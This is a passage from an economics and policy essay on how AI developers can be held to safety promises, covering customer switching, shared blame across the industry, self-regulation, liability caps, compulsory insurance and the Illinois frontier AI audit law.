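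Evidence on whether companies buy from several developers is weaker, and much of it comes from investors with a stake in the answer. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, surveyed 100 companies in 2025 and reported that 37 percent used five or more models. The same year, Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, found that 11 percent of the teams it surveyed had changed provider in the previous year. These findings are compatible, because a company can use several models for different jobs and rarely switch the provider for any of them. A company that already has a second supplier can move work to it more quickly, so s is higher, though the rent may be lower.

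### Customers who are also rivals

Windsurf is a coding tool built partly on Claude. In June 2025 its chief executive, Varun Mohan, said Anthropic had cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to several Claude models with less than five days' notice. News reports at the time said OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be odd for Anthropic to be selling Claude to OpenAI, and also mentioned the shortage of computing capacity. OpenAI's purchase fell through, another company bought Windsurf, and Windsurf regained its access to Claude.

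OpenAI made a similar decision a year later. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), published on 28 August, it said it intended to end the access of Cursor, another coding tool, and proposed 12 November as the date, which gave Cursor about eleven weeks' notice. SpaceX owns the company behind the competing Grok models.

Neither developer hid what it was doing, so these decisions were not breaches in the sense used here. But they show that a developer will give up a customer's business when serving that customer helps a rival. In Levin's terms, the harm from helping a competitor cancels the gain from trade, so none is left to support a promise. An assessor should leave out any customer that the developer might soon regard as a competitor.

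An announced cutoff also creates a last round. A customer worth $2 million a month with two months of service left can hold the developer only to promises worth up to about $3.5 million. Beyond that, the main restraint on the developer is its worry that other customers are watching. Those customers might reasonably conclude that they would get the same treatment if a rival bought them, but keep using the service because they don't expect to be acquired.

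The cloud companies are the most complicated case. Their marketplaces provided 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's prospectus, quoted in *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue* (Alba, Torrence and Day, 2026), describes the companies as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". They can see Anthropic's prices, and the prospectus warns that they could favour their own models. A business that buys Claude through its cloud account can leave more easily, because it can often try another model there without finding a new supplier.

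But Amazon and Google would lose money by punishing Anthropic. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that each holds a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, so each would lose several cents of every dollar that a boycott took off Anthropic's value. They have enough influence to enforce a promise, but their investments give them a reason not to use it.

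### Dependence and scarce capacity

A customer that can't easily leave has a weak threat, however well it monitors the service. Suppose moving to another developer would cost $10 million. At a discount rate of 1 percent a month, the customer stays unless poor service costs it more than $100,000 a month. Below that level the developer can cheat the customer openly, and only a refund or a court can stop the cheating. The customer could still send new projects elsewhere, a milder but more believable punishment.

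In a Zapier poll of 500 US executives, reported by ITPro, 47 percent said their company would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier shut off the service the next day, and 81 percent were at least slightly nervous about being locked in. Zapier sells automation software, so it has a commercial interest in such worries, and a company that couldn't cope with a sudden shutdown might still manage a planned move. Even so, many customers would need months to carry out a threat to leave.

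The shortage of chips further weakens a customer's threat to leave. If the departing customer earned the developer $2 million a month, and the next company in the queue would earn it $1.5 million from the same chips, the developer loses only $500,000 a month. The promises that the customer can enforce then fall from $180 million to $45 million. The developer can also use the freed chips for research. Tom's Hardware estimates that at most 27 percent of Anthropic's computing spending in early 2026 went to serving customers.

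The shortage looks unlikely to end soon. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026), summarising a Wall Street Journal story about a draft of the prospectus, says that the big cloud companies had been unwilling to supply all the capacity Anthropic needed. Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* says that Anthropic's agreement to lease computing power from SpaceX can be ended on 90 days' notice from 2027.

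### Harm that the customer doesn't bear

A relational contract protects what the two firms value. Levin's total includes only the developer's gain and the customer's gain. A bank may monitor a model closely for errors in its own accounts but have no reason to ask whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

Both firms may even gain from the breach. If skipping the tests brings a better model a month sooner, a customer that wants the model has no reason to punish the developer. Raising q to 1 would not help, because the customer could know about the breach and still stay. In the example with the five largest customers, s would fall from 1 to 0 for them, and the expected loss would drop from $480 million to $44 million.

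Anthropic's prospectus describes a duty to people affected by the company's conduct, including outsiders. Under Delaware law, though, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over that duty, so neither customers nor the people harmed can enforce it.

Some large buyers care about part of the danger because they could be sued over what their AI agents do to strangers. Governments also buy AI, and they answer to the people a model might harm. Either kind of buyer could require particular safety tests, inspect the results, and withhold payment if the developer didn't provide them. A private company would probably insist first on tests for risks to its own business.

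## Work out how much of the blame is shared

A bank that catches a developer cheating knows which company to blame, but the public often doesn't. Someone who hears that an AI agent broke into a stranger's computers may remember only that "AI" did it and trust every developer a little less. Trust in a whole industry is called its collective reputation. A developer that damages it suffers only part of the harm, which weakens the deterrent in the no-breach condition.

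Klein and Leffler assume that buyers know who made what they bought. The two add in a footnote that if buyers don't know, one firm's poor quality reduces future sales for every firm in the industry, and quality falls. This is a free-rider problem, because each firm keeps everything it saves by cheating while its rivals bear most of the loss.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that trust is worth $40 billion to an industry and a scandal destroys $10 billion of it. If the public can't tell the firms apart, an offender with 30 percent of the business loses $3 billion. If the public knows who was responsible, customers might take $10 billion of business from the offender alone and give $6 billion of it to its rivals.

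| Invented example | Offender | Rivals | Whole industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Customers blame everyone** | −$3 billion | −$7 billion | −$10 billion |
| **Customers blame the offender and switch** | −$10 billion | +$6 billion | −$4 billion |

A breach that gains the offender $5 billion is profitable in the first case but not in the second. When customers switch, each firm also has a reason to keep a visibly cleaner record than its rivals, because it can win their customers after a scandal.

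The 30 percent market share applies only to an estimate that starts from the industry's loss. R and s already describe one developer's business, so an assessor who measured them from that developer's loss of customers shouldn't multiply by its market share.

Shared blame also gives an honest developer less to protect, because a rival's scandal can destroy its reputation rent. If this risk raised h, the less patient developer's monthly chance of an ending, from 3 to 5 percent, the most that developer could lose through its own breach would fall from $1.94 billion to $1.36 billion.

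### How distrust outlasts a scandal

*A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole 1996) treats a group's reputation as the combined reputations of its members, whose individual records outsiders see only imperfectly. A member would have no reason to behave well if outsiders could see none of its past, and the group's reputation wouldn't matter if they could see all of it.

In the 1993 draft, Tirole applies the idea to corruption. Some people are always honest, some always cheat, and the rest are opportunists who compare the gain from cheating with the trust they would lose. The same reasoning works for firms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 percent of firms are honest, 10 percent always cheat and 50 percent are opportunists. If a firm has ever cheated, buyers have a 50 percent chance of finding out. They deal on trusting terms only if they are at least 75 percent sure the firm will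 treat them honestly.

While the opportunists behave, a firm with no known offences is honest about 95 percent of the time, so buyers trust it. Then, in one unusually tempting year, every opportunist cheats. Half of them escape notice, so the chance that a firm with no known offences is honest falls to 57 percent, and buyers stop trusting all such firms.

Opportunists who have cheated have less to gain from behaving well, since buyers may discover their past anyway. Newcomers have done nothing wrong, but buyers can't tell them from old offenders. If newcomers replaced a tenth of the firms each year and behaved honestly, buyers would start trusting clean-looking firms again after about five years. But an opportunist that won't wait that long for a reward cheats from the start, so buyers never regain their trust. Tirole also gives an example, which he doesn't present as a general result, in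 which a brief crackdown fails because cheating resumes when it ends.

The trap is a poor fit for the largest AI developers, because customers know roughly how long each has existed. But even a well-known developer has less reason to behave well if the public already believes that all AI companies cut corners.

### Whether customers blame the offender or the industry

The 2007 toy recalls in the United States are a good test. Retailers had to take recalled toys off the shelves, so any further fall in sales reflected what parents thought of the remaining toys. *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects* (Freedman, Kearney and Lederman, 2009) uses monthly sales of infant and preschool toys from 2005 to 2007. Most of the recalls concerned lead, and almost all the toys came from China.

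Manufacturers' Christmas sales of the types of toy they had recalled were about 30 percent lower. Manufacturers with no recalls also sold about 25 percent less than in 2005. Manufacturers with recalls did better than those without in the types of toy they hadn't recalled, so parents apparently didn't hold a recall against everything a company made. Freedman and colleagues suggest that parents may not have known which company made which toy, or that large manufacturers spent money to win them back.

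The 25 percent figure is uncertain because toy fashions change every year and there is no obvious way to measure what sales would otherwise have been. Freedman and colleagues point out that video game sales rose by about 43 percent between 2006 and 2007 and book sales were flat, so a general economic slump is an unlikely explanation. But some parents may have bought video games instead of toys for reasons unrelated to lead.

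In September 2015, US regulators disclosed that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software to cheat emissions tests. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) estimated how this one company's deception affected other German carmakers by comparing changes in sales and modelling what buyers were willing to pay. Buyers valued the other German companies' cars at $2,057 less on average, and annual sales were 34.6 percent lower than they would have been without the scandal. Part of that gap could come from buyers switching to the carmakers used for comparison. Still, the result goes against the idea that rivals benefit when the public knows exactly who cheated, since Volkswagen's closest rivals lost sales because they were also German.

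In 2008, Chinese dairy products were found to contain melamine, an industrial chemical. Bai, Gazze and Wang (2019), in *Collective Reputation in Trade*, compared firms' exports using customs-style records by firm and product, and official inspection reports. Export revenue at the contaminated firms fell by 84 percent relative to the national industrial trend. The effect on uncontaminated firms was 64 percent as large, which implies a fall of roughly 54 percent. Firms that government inspectors had cleared did no better than uninspected firms. The damage was smaller in countries where people knew more about who was involved, and new firms suffered more than established ones.

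Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis found that eBay buyers who had a bad experience with one seller were less likely to buy from anyone on eBay again, even though they could see which seller had let them down. Public ratings did little to help buyers tell sellers apart, since the typical seller had almost entirely positive feedback. When eBay changed its search results to favour sellers with better records, buyers became more likely to return. The platform could therefore repair some of the damage by using information that buyers didn't have.

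In all of these cases, innocent firms lost business too. But economists tend to study famous scandals, and a small breach that only a few customers notice is less likely to damage the whole industry. The evidence suggests that blame spreads further when other firms use the practice that caused the harm and when buyers know little about individual firms.

For AI, the two example promises differ greatly in how much of the blame is shared. A customer who receives answers from a weaker model knows which company sent the bill and can try a rival the same day. An accident after a skipped safety test is more like lead in toys, because several developers build their agents in similar ways, few outsiders know who ran which tests, and both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed security incidents in the summer of 2026. An assessor should therefore expect rivals to bear more of the blame for a safety breach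 than for a switch to a weaker model.

### Two industries that tried to police themselves

Shared blame gives an industry a reason to discipline its members. In the invented example, the rivals would lose $7 billion, so they could justify spending a good deal to prevent the scandal.

Chemical companies tried this after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that favourable opinion of the American chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent between 1980 and 1990. Industry polls showed that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between companies. In 1989 the main trade association, with about 180 members, created Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it.

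The programme listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for pollution. Each company chose its own goals, judged its own progress and sent the association a yearly report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the rules, but hadn't expelled any when King and Lenox wrote. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". One reason for this leniency was antitrust law, which often limits how far competitors may penalise each other.

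King and Lenox explain how such a programme can make things worse. A company with a poor record can join to hide it, and once every member displays the same badge, outsiders lose one way of telling good firms from bad. Their results, published in 2000, fit this explanation. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that members were improving more slowly than the rest of the industry. An industry representative replied that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes.

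A later, larger study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and allowed for the fact that companies chose whether to join. Plants whose owners had joined released about 16 percent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants whose owners had not. In separate work, the same economists found that membership reduced accidents. An explosion is hard to hide and expensive for the plant's owner, while extra pollution can go unnoticed, so companies may have made an effort only where they had their own reasons to.

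The operators of American nuclear power stations took a different approach after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose inspectors visit and grade each plant. The chief executives learn each other's grades at a private meeting, and the companies' joint insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. According to King and Lenox, the institute had twice passed its findings to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which made its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown.

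American reactors became much more reliable over the following decades, but it is hard to say how much of this was due to the institute. Every operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and the government tightened its own rules in the same period. The institute also had an easier task than the chemical association. Most power companies then had a local monopoly, so they could admit weaknesses to each other without losing customers.

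In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King looks back on this research and identifies what effective programmes have in common: campaign groups or the threat of government regulation put pressure on members, someone impartial checks whether they comply, and members have a forum for changing the rules. The nuclear institute had inspectors and a regulator that could close a plant, while Responsible Care began with neither. Its organisers later added outside checks, and *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* dates the requirement for independent certification of every participant to 2005.

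### What AI companies have set up

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest AI equivalent of a trade association for safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. Its members fund safety research and develop common practices, and in 2025 they agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. None of this work involves inspecting or penalising members.

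Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026 with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

| | **Responsible Care, as founded** | **Nuclear institute** | **White House accord** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who checks** | Each company checks itself | The institute's inspectors | An external auditor |
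| **Penalty for falling short** | Pressure from other members | Bad grades, dearer insurance, referral to the regulator | None in law |
| **Regulator behind it** | None with a role in the programme | One that can shut a plant | None with a power to enforce it |

An auditor makes the accord stronger than the original Responsible Care. But unlike the nuclear inspectors' findings, an auditor's findings may have no consequences if the company can keep them private. The signatories also compete for the same customers, so they have more reason than the power companies did to hide problems from each other.

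The US Federal Trade Commission could supply some of the missing pressure. On 30 September an official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and breaking a public promise may count as deception. It also enforces competition law, so it could object if developers agreed to punish each other for breaking promises.

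An industry-wide inquiry is itself a form of shared blame, because careful and careless companies alike have to answer its questions. Findings about individual companies could help customers tell them apart, but only if customers believe the regulator. The Chinese dairy firms that inspectors cleared gained nothing from being cleared.

Polls show that the industry starts with little trust. In a Pew Research Center report from April 2025, 59 percent of American adults and 55 percent of AI experts had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Pew asked about companies in general, so the results can't show whether people distinguish between developers, and they predate the incidents of 2026. A more useful poll would name the companies and repeat the question after each incident. If trust in all of them fell together, an assessor should treat the blame as shared.

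### The example with shared blame

Suppose the less patient developer in the invented example earns 30 percent of the industry's reputation rent, and customers who discover that it skipped its safety tests withdraw a tenth of their trust from every developer. The industry loses $647 million in present value, including $194 million for the offender. Skipping the tests gains the offender $300 million, so it profits even if customers are certain to find out. The industry's loss is more than twice that gain.

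A joint penalty could change this. If inspectors had a 90 percent chance of discovering the breach, a fine of about $140 million on top of the lost trust would deter it. At a 10 percent chance, the fine would have to be about $2.8 billion. Companies are unlikely to give a trade association the power to fine them that much, so a body that can't inspect its members probably can't deter breaches.

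## Compare the largest penalty with the largest harm

Neither a fine nor lost trust can take more from a developer than it has, and shareholders can lose no more than they invested. The harm from an accident has no such limit. Once the harm exceeds what the company is worth, a larger accident costs the company nothing extra, so it has no financial reason to prevent the additional harm.

### Injurers who cannot pay in full

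Lawyers call people "judgment proof" when they can't pay what a court orders. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) worked out how such people behave. Someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm treats the accident as a $30,000 loss. That person will take up some activities too dangerous to be worthwhile and will take too little care. Shavell's example is an electric company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of damage.

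Let x be what the injurer spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident, and L the harm it would do. Society does best when x + p(x) × L is as small as possible. Suppose the injurer is liable for every accident, is indifferent to risk, and has assets y that are smaller than L. The injurer then minimises x + p(x) × y, so each dollar of care saves the injurer less than it saves society.

The same reasoning applies to customers, who can withdraw only the profit that a company would otherwise have made from them. But Shavell's y counts only current assets, and Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, objects that this leaves out future profits and everything owners value besides money. Using the company's market value for y answers the objection about profits, since investors pay for future profits when they buy shares. Court damages and lost trust together can't take more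 than that value, so if customers leave first, less remains for the victims.

### A safeguard that society would buy

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a $2 billion safeguard lowers the chance of a $10 trillion disaster from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Society avoids $10 billion of expected harm, five times the cost. Even if the disaster would wipe out a company worth $1 trillion, the safeguard saves that company only $1 billion in expected losses, half the cost, so the company will not buy it just to protect itself.

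The table varies the company's value and how much the safeguard lowers the chance of disaster. Each cell shows the expected saving and whether it covers the $2 billion.

| Reduction in the chance of disaster | Society | Company worth $100 billion | Company worth $1 trillion | Company worth $4 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.01 percentage points** | $1 billion, no | $10 million, no | $100 million, no | $400 million, no |
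| **0.1 percentage points** | $10 billion, yes | $100 million, no | $1 billion, no | $4 billion, yes |
| **0.5 percentage points** | $50 billion, yes | $500 million, no | $5 billion, yes | $20 billion, yes |

The $1 trillion company and society disagree about the safeguard if it reduces the risk by between 0.02 and 0.2 points, and agree otherwise. In general, a company worth a tenth of the harm will spend at most a tenth of what the safeguard is worth to society.

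Even this figure is generous, because it assumes that the disaster would cost the company everything, while share prices have barely reacted when companies harmed outsiders. Counting only lost trust gives a far smaller figure. The less patient developer's reputation rent is worth at most $1.94 billion, and 0.1 percent of that is about $2 million, a thousandth of the cost of the safeguard.

Shavell found that the choice of liability rule can narrow the gap. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than it should have. If courts counted the safeguard as part of proper care, the $1 trillion company would escape liability by buying it and save 0.3 percent of $1 trillion, or $3 billion, which is more than the safeguard costs. Customers would have a similar effect if they forgave a careful developer for an accident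 and abandoned a careless one, but they would have to know which developers were careful.

### What quiet years reveal

A long record without disasters says little about that. Suppose a careful developer has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing a disaster and a careless one has a 1 percent chance, and an assessor initially thinks the two equally likely. A careful developer gets through ten years without a disaster 99.0 percent of the time, and a careless one 90.4 percent. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a developer with ten quiet years is careful is

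0.990 / (0.990 + 0.904) = 52 percent

The assessor has learned almost nothing and would need about 243 quiet years to become 90 percent sure. The $2 billion safeguard is even harder to detect. If its effect on the risk were the same every year, ten quiet years would move the estimate from 50 to 50.25 percent. A single disaster would cut the estimate for the first pair of developers from 50 to 9 percent, but only after the harm had occurred.

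Near misses are more informative than disasters because they happen more often. If they are twenty times as common, a careful developer has a near miss in 2 percent of years and a careless developer does in 20 percent. Ten years without a near miss would raise the estimated probability that a developer is careful to 88 percent, provided the developer couldn't hide near misses.

### Disasters with no later round

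The no-breach condition depends on customers being able to take their business elsewhere next month. After a large enough disaster, there may be no working market or court. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, points out in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that nobody can sue after human extinction, and that much smaller catastrophes could still bankrupt the companies responsible. The remaining penalty is the developer's own loss in the disaster, which is also limited by its market value. This is the same shared risk that can give rivals a reason to pace themselves.

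### Reasons to expect more caution

People who run AI companies would be among the victims of an extinction-level disaster, so they have more at stake than their shares. A hypothetical founder who owns 1.5 percent of the $1 trillion company, and would certainly die in the disaster, would bear $30 million of the safeguard's cost. Protecting the founder's $15 billion stake from a 0.1-percentage-point risk is worth $15 million. The other $15 million is worth paying only if the founder values staying alive at more than $15 billion.

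Some very rich people might, but most disasters, even very expensive ones, would not kill the founder. A founder who thinks a rival has a 50% chance of causing the same disaster anyway gets only half the benefit from the safeguard. Founders may also underestimate the risk. Trout lists overconfidence among the problems of a young industry with many startups, and a founder who thinks the danger is a tenth of its true size will value the safeguard at a tenth of its worth.

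A company's entire future profit is an enormous amount to put at risk, and the cap doesn't matter for accidents that cost less than the company is worth. Trout asked whether frontier developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. On 2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, while several startups, possibly including OpenAI and Anthropic, might have gone bankrupt. Trout thought those two might have been able to raise the money from investors instead. But a $10 trillion harm is 500 times as large as the one Trout considered.

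Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has an interest in the subject, concludes that inability to pay isn't the industry's main problem. Trout guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't behave differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. If that is right, the race for market share matters more at this scale than the limit on what a company can pay, and putting more money at stake would not make developers much more careful.

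Smaller accidents might also serve as warnings, letting customers and governments act before a catastrophe. This is the most promising reply, and one proposal depends on it.

### Making near misses expensive

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. Courts sometimes award punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim. Weil wants courts to award them after a smaller accident linked to a catastrophic risk, and to base the amount on the harm that could have followed. According to a companion piece, *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the aim is for developers to expect to pay damages roughly equal to the harm they expect to cause.

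Using the earlier numbers, suppose near misses are a hundred times as likely as the disaster, so that the chance of one is 30 percent without the safeguard and 20 percent with it. The expected harm from the disaster without the safeguard is $30 billion. For the company to pay that much in expected damages for near misses, courts would have to award $100 billion for each one. The safeguard then saves the company 10 percent of $100 billion, or $10 billion, which is the same amount it saves society, and the company buys it.

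The company's value limits the penalty again if near misses are rare. If they were only five times as likely as the disaster, each award would have to be $2 trillion, twice what the company is worth. The harm in this example is ten times the company's value, so the method works in full only if near misses are at least ten times as likely as the disaster. Weil concedes, in an exchange with readers, that the framework wouldn't work well if decision-makers expect few warnings.

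Weil also accepts that developers might learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the catastrophic risk. Weil therefore proposes allowing punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the small accident would also reduce the catastrophic risk. A court would need good evidence of that link and would have to quantify the risk of a disaster that never occurred.

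American law would have to change as well. Courts generally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and have no precedent for basing them on harm that didn't happen. Victims of ordinary accidents must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care, and not releasing a model doesn't count as a reasonable precaution. Weil wants strict liability for some AI harms and thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make these changes. Geistfeld (2026) warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability would duplicate insurance people already hold, and could cost them more than the added safety is worth.

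*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) responds to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see lawsuits as a stopgap until regulators have proper powers. The arithmetic above favours neither side outright, because lawsuits can work where near misses are common, but a rule that applies before release is needed where they aren't.

### Compulsory insurance

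Insurance can replace a rare, ruinous loss with a yearly premium. If the $1 trillion company had to insure the whole $10 trillion, a fair premium would be $30 billion without the safeguard and $20 billion with it, so the company would pay $2 billion for the safeguard to save $10 billion in premiums.

Few companies would buy such cover by choice. In Shavell's example, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that the injurer could never have covered itself. Compulsory insurance solves this only if the insurer can observe how careful the company is and charge accordingly. If it can't, a fully insured company in Shavell's model takes no care, which is worse than leaving it uninsured with its own assets at risk. An insurer can check that a power company has installed a valve more easily than it can check how well the company trains its operators. A developer's safety tests are more like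 the training, so they would be harder to check.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adds that such rules can shut out companies that have few assets but whose activities would have been worthwhile. In AI, that could favour the largest developers.

The bigger obstacle is the size of the policy. Trout's $20 billion ceiling is 0.2 percent of the harm in the example. The surplus of all American property and casualty insurers, about $1.1 trillion, is 11 percent of it. Insurance at these levels can't make a developer bear the cost of the worst disasters, though an insurer with its own money at risk might monitor the developer's precautions better than customers do. Trout therefore favours a narrow requirement to insure against catastrophes through one specialist insurer, ideally owned by the developers it covers. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*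 (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes raising more money through catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their investment if a specified disaster happens.

### The nuclear model

American nuclear power has operated under a limit of this kind since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), reactor operators pay for accidents whether or not they are at fault, private and public insurance share the cost, and the federal government backs them. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that the act caps liability at the most insurance the industry can obtain, but does not limit the harm.

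Trout's earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), proposes applying the model to AI, with a cap well above what a developer could pay from its own funds and compulsory insurance up to the cap. Because bankruptcy already limits a company's liability, such a cap would raise the amount at stake. But victims or taxpayers would still bear any harm above the cap, and lawmakers would first have to define which AI incidents count.

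*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also calls for a federal backstop for AI losses that private insurers can't absorb. A free backstop would weaken developers' incentive to take care, because they would expect the government to pay. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, addresses this by having the government charge developers a fee based on their risk. Experts, including some at the developers, would estimate that risk under a scoring method designed to reward honest answers.

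A fee based on experts' estimates of the odds of disaster comes closest to closing the gap between penalty and harm, because the developer pays while it still has the money. In the example, the safeguard would cut the fee by $10 billion. The estimates need not be very accurate, since the developer would still buy the safeguard if the experts detected only a quarter of its effect. But they could easily miss the effect entirely, because they would be estimating the odds of a disaster that has never happened.

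### What the Illinois law adds

No state has gone that far. On 6 July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the act closely follows the laws of California and New York. It is the first to require an annual independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

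From January 2028, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an outside auditor to check that it does. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and its pay may not depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, and the developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of learning of them.

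The audit could deter developers more than the fines. The fines, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, are as weak as California's. But an auditor would probably notice missing safety tests, which raises the chance of discovery. In the invented example, that chance was far too low to stop the developer from skipping the tests.

The developer still writes the plan, so it can pass by promising little. It also chooses its auditor, which creates a conflict of interest. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, criticises a similar scheme of licensed private verifiers for the same conflict, and prefers insurers because they would lose their own capital if they judged a developer too leniently.

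The act defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. A $1 trillion company could pay for the damage in such an incident many times over, so at that scale the obstacle is proving fault. The act doesn't create a right to sue or require insurance, but it leaves existing rights unchanged, so people harmed by a model could still sue for negligence. An audit report showing that the developer had ignored its own plan might help them win.
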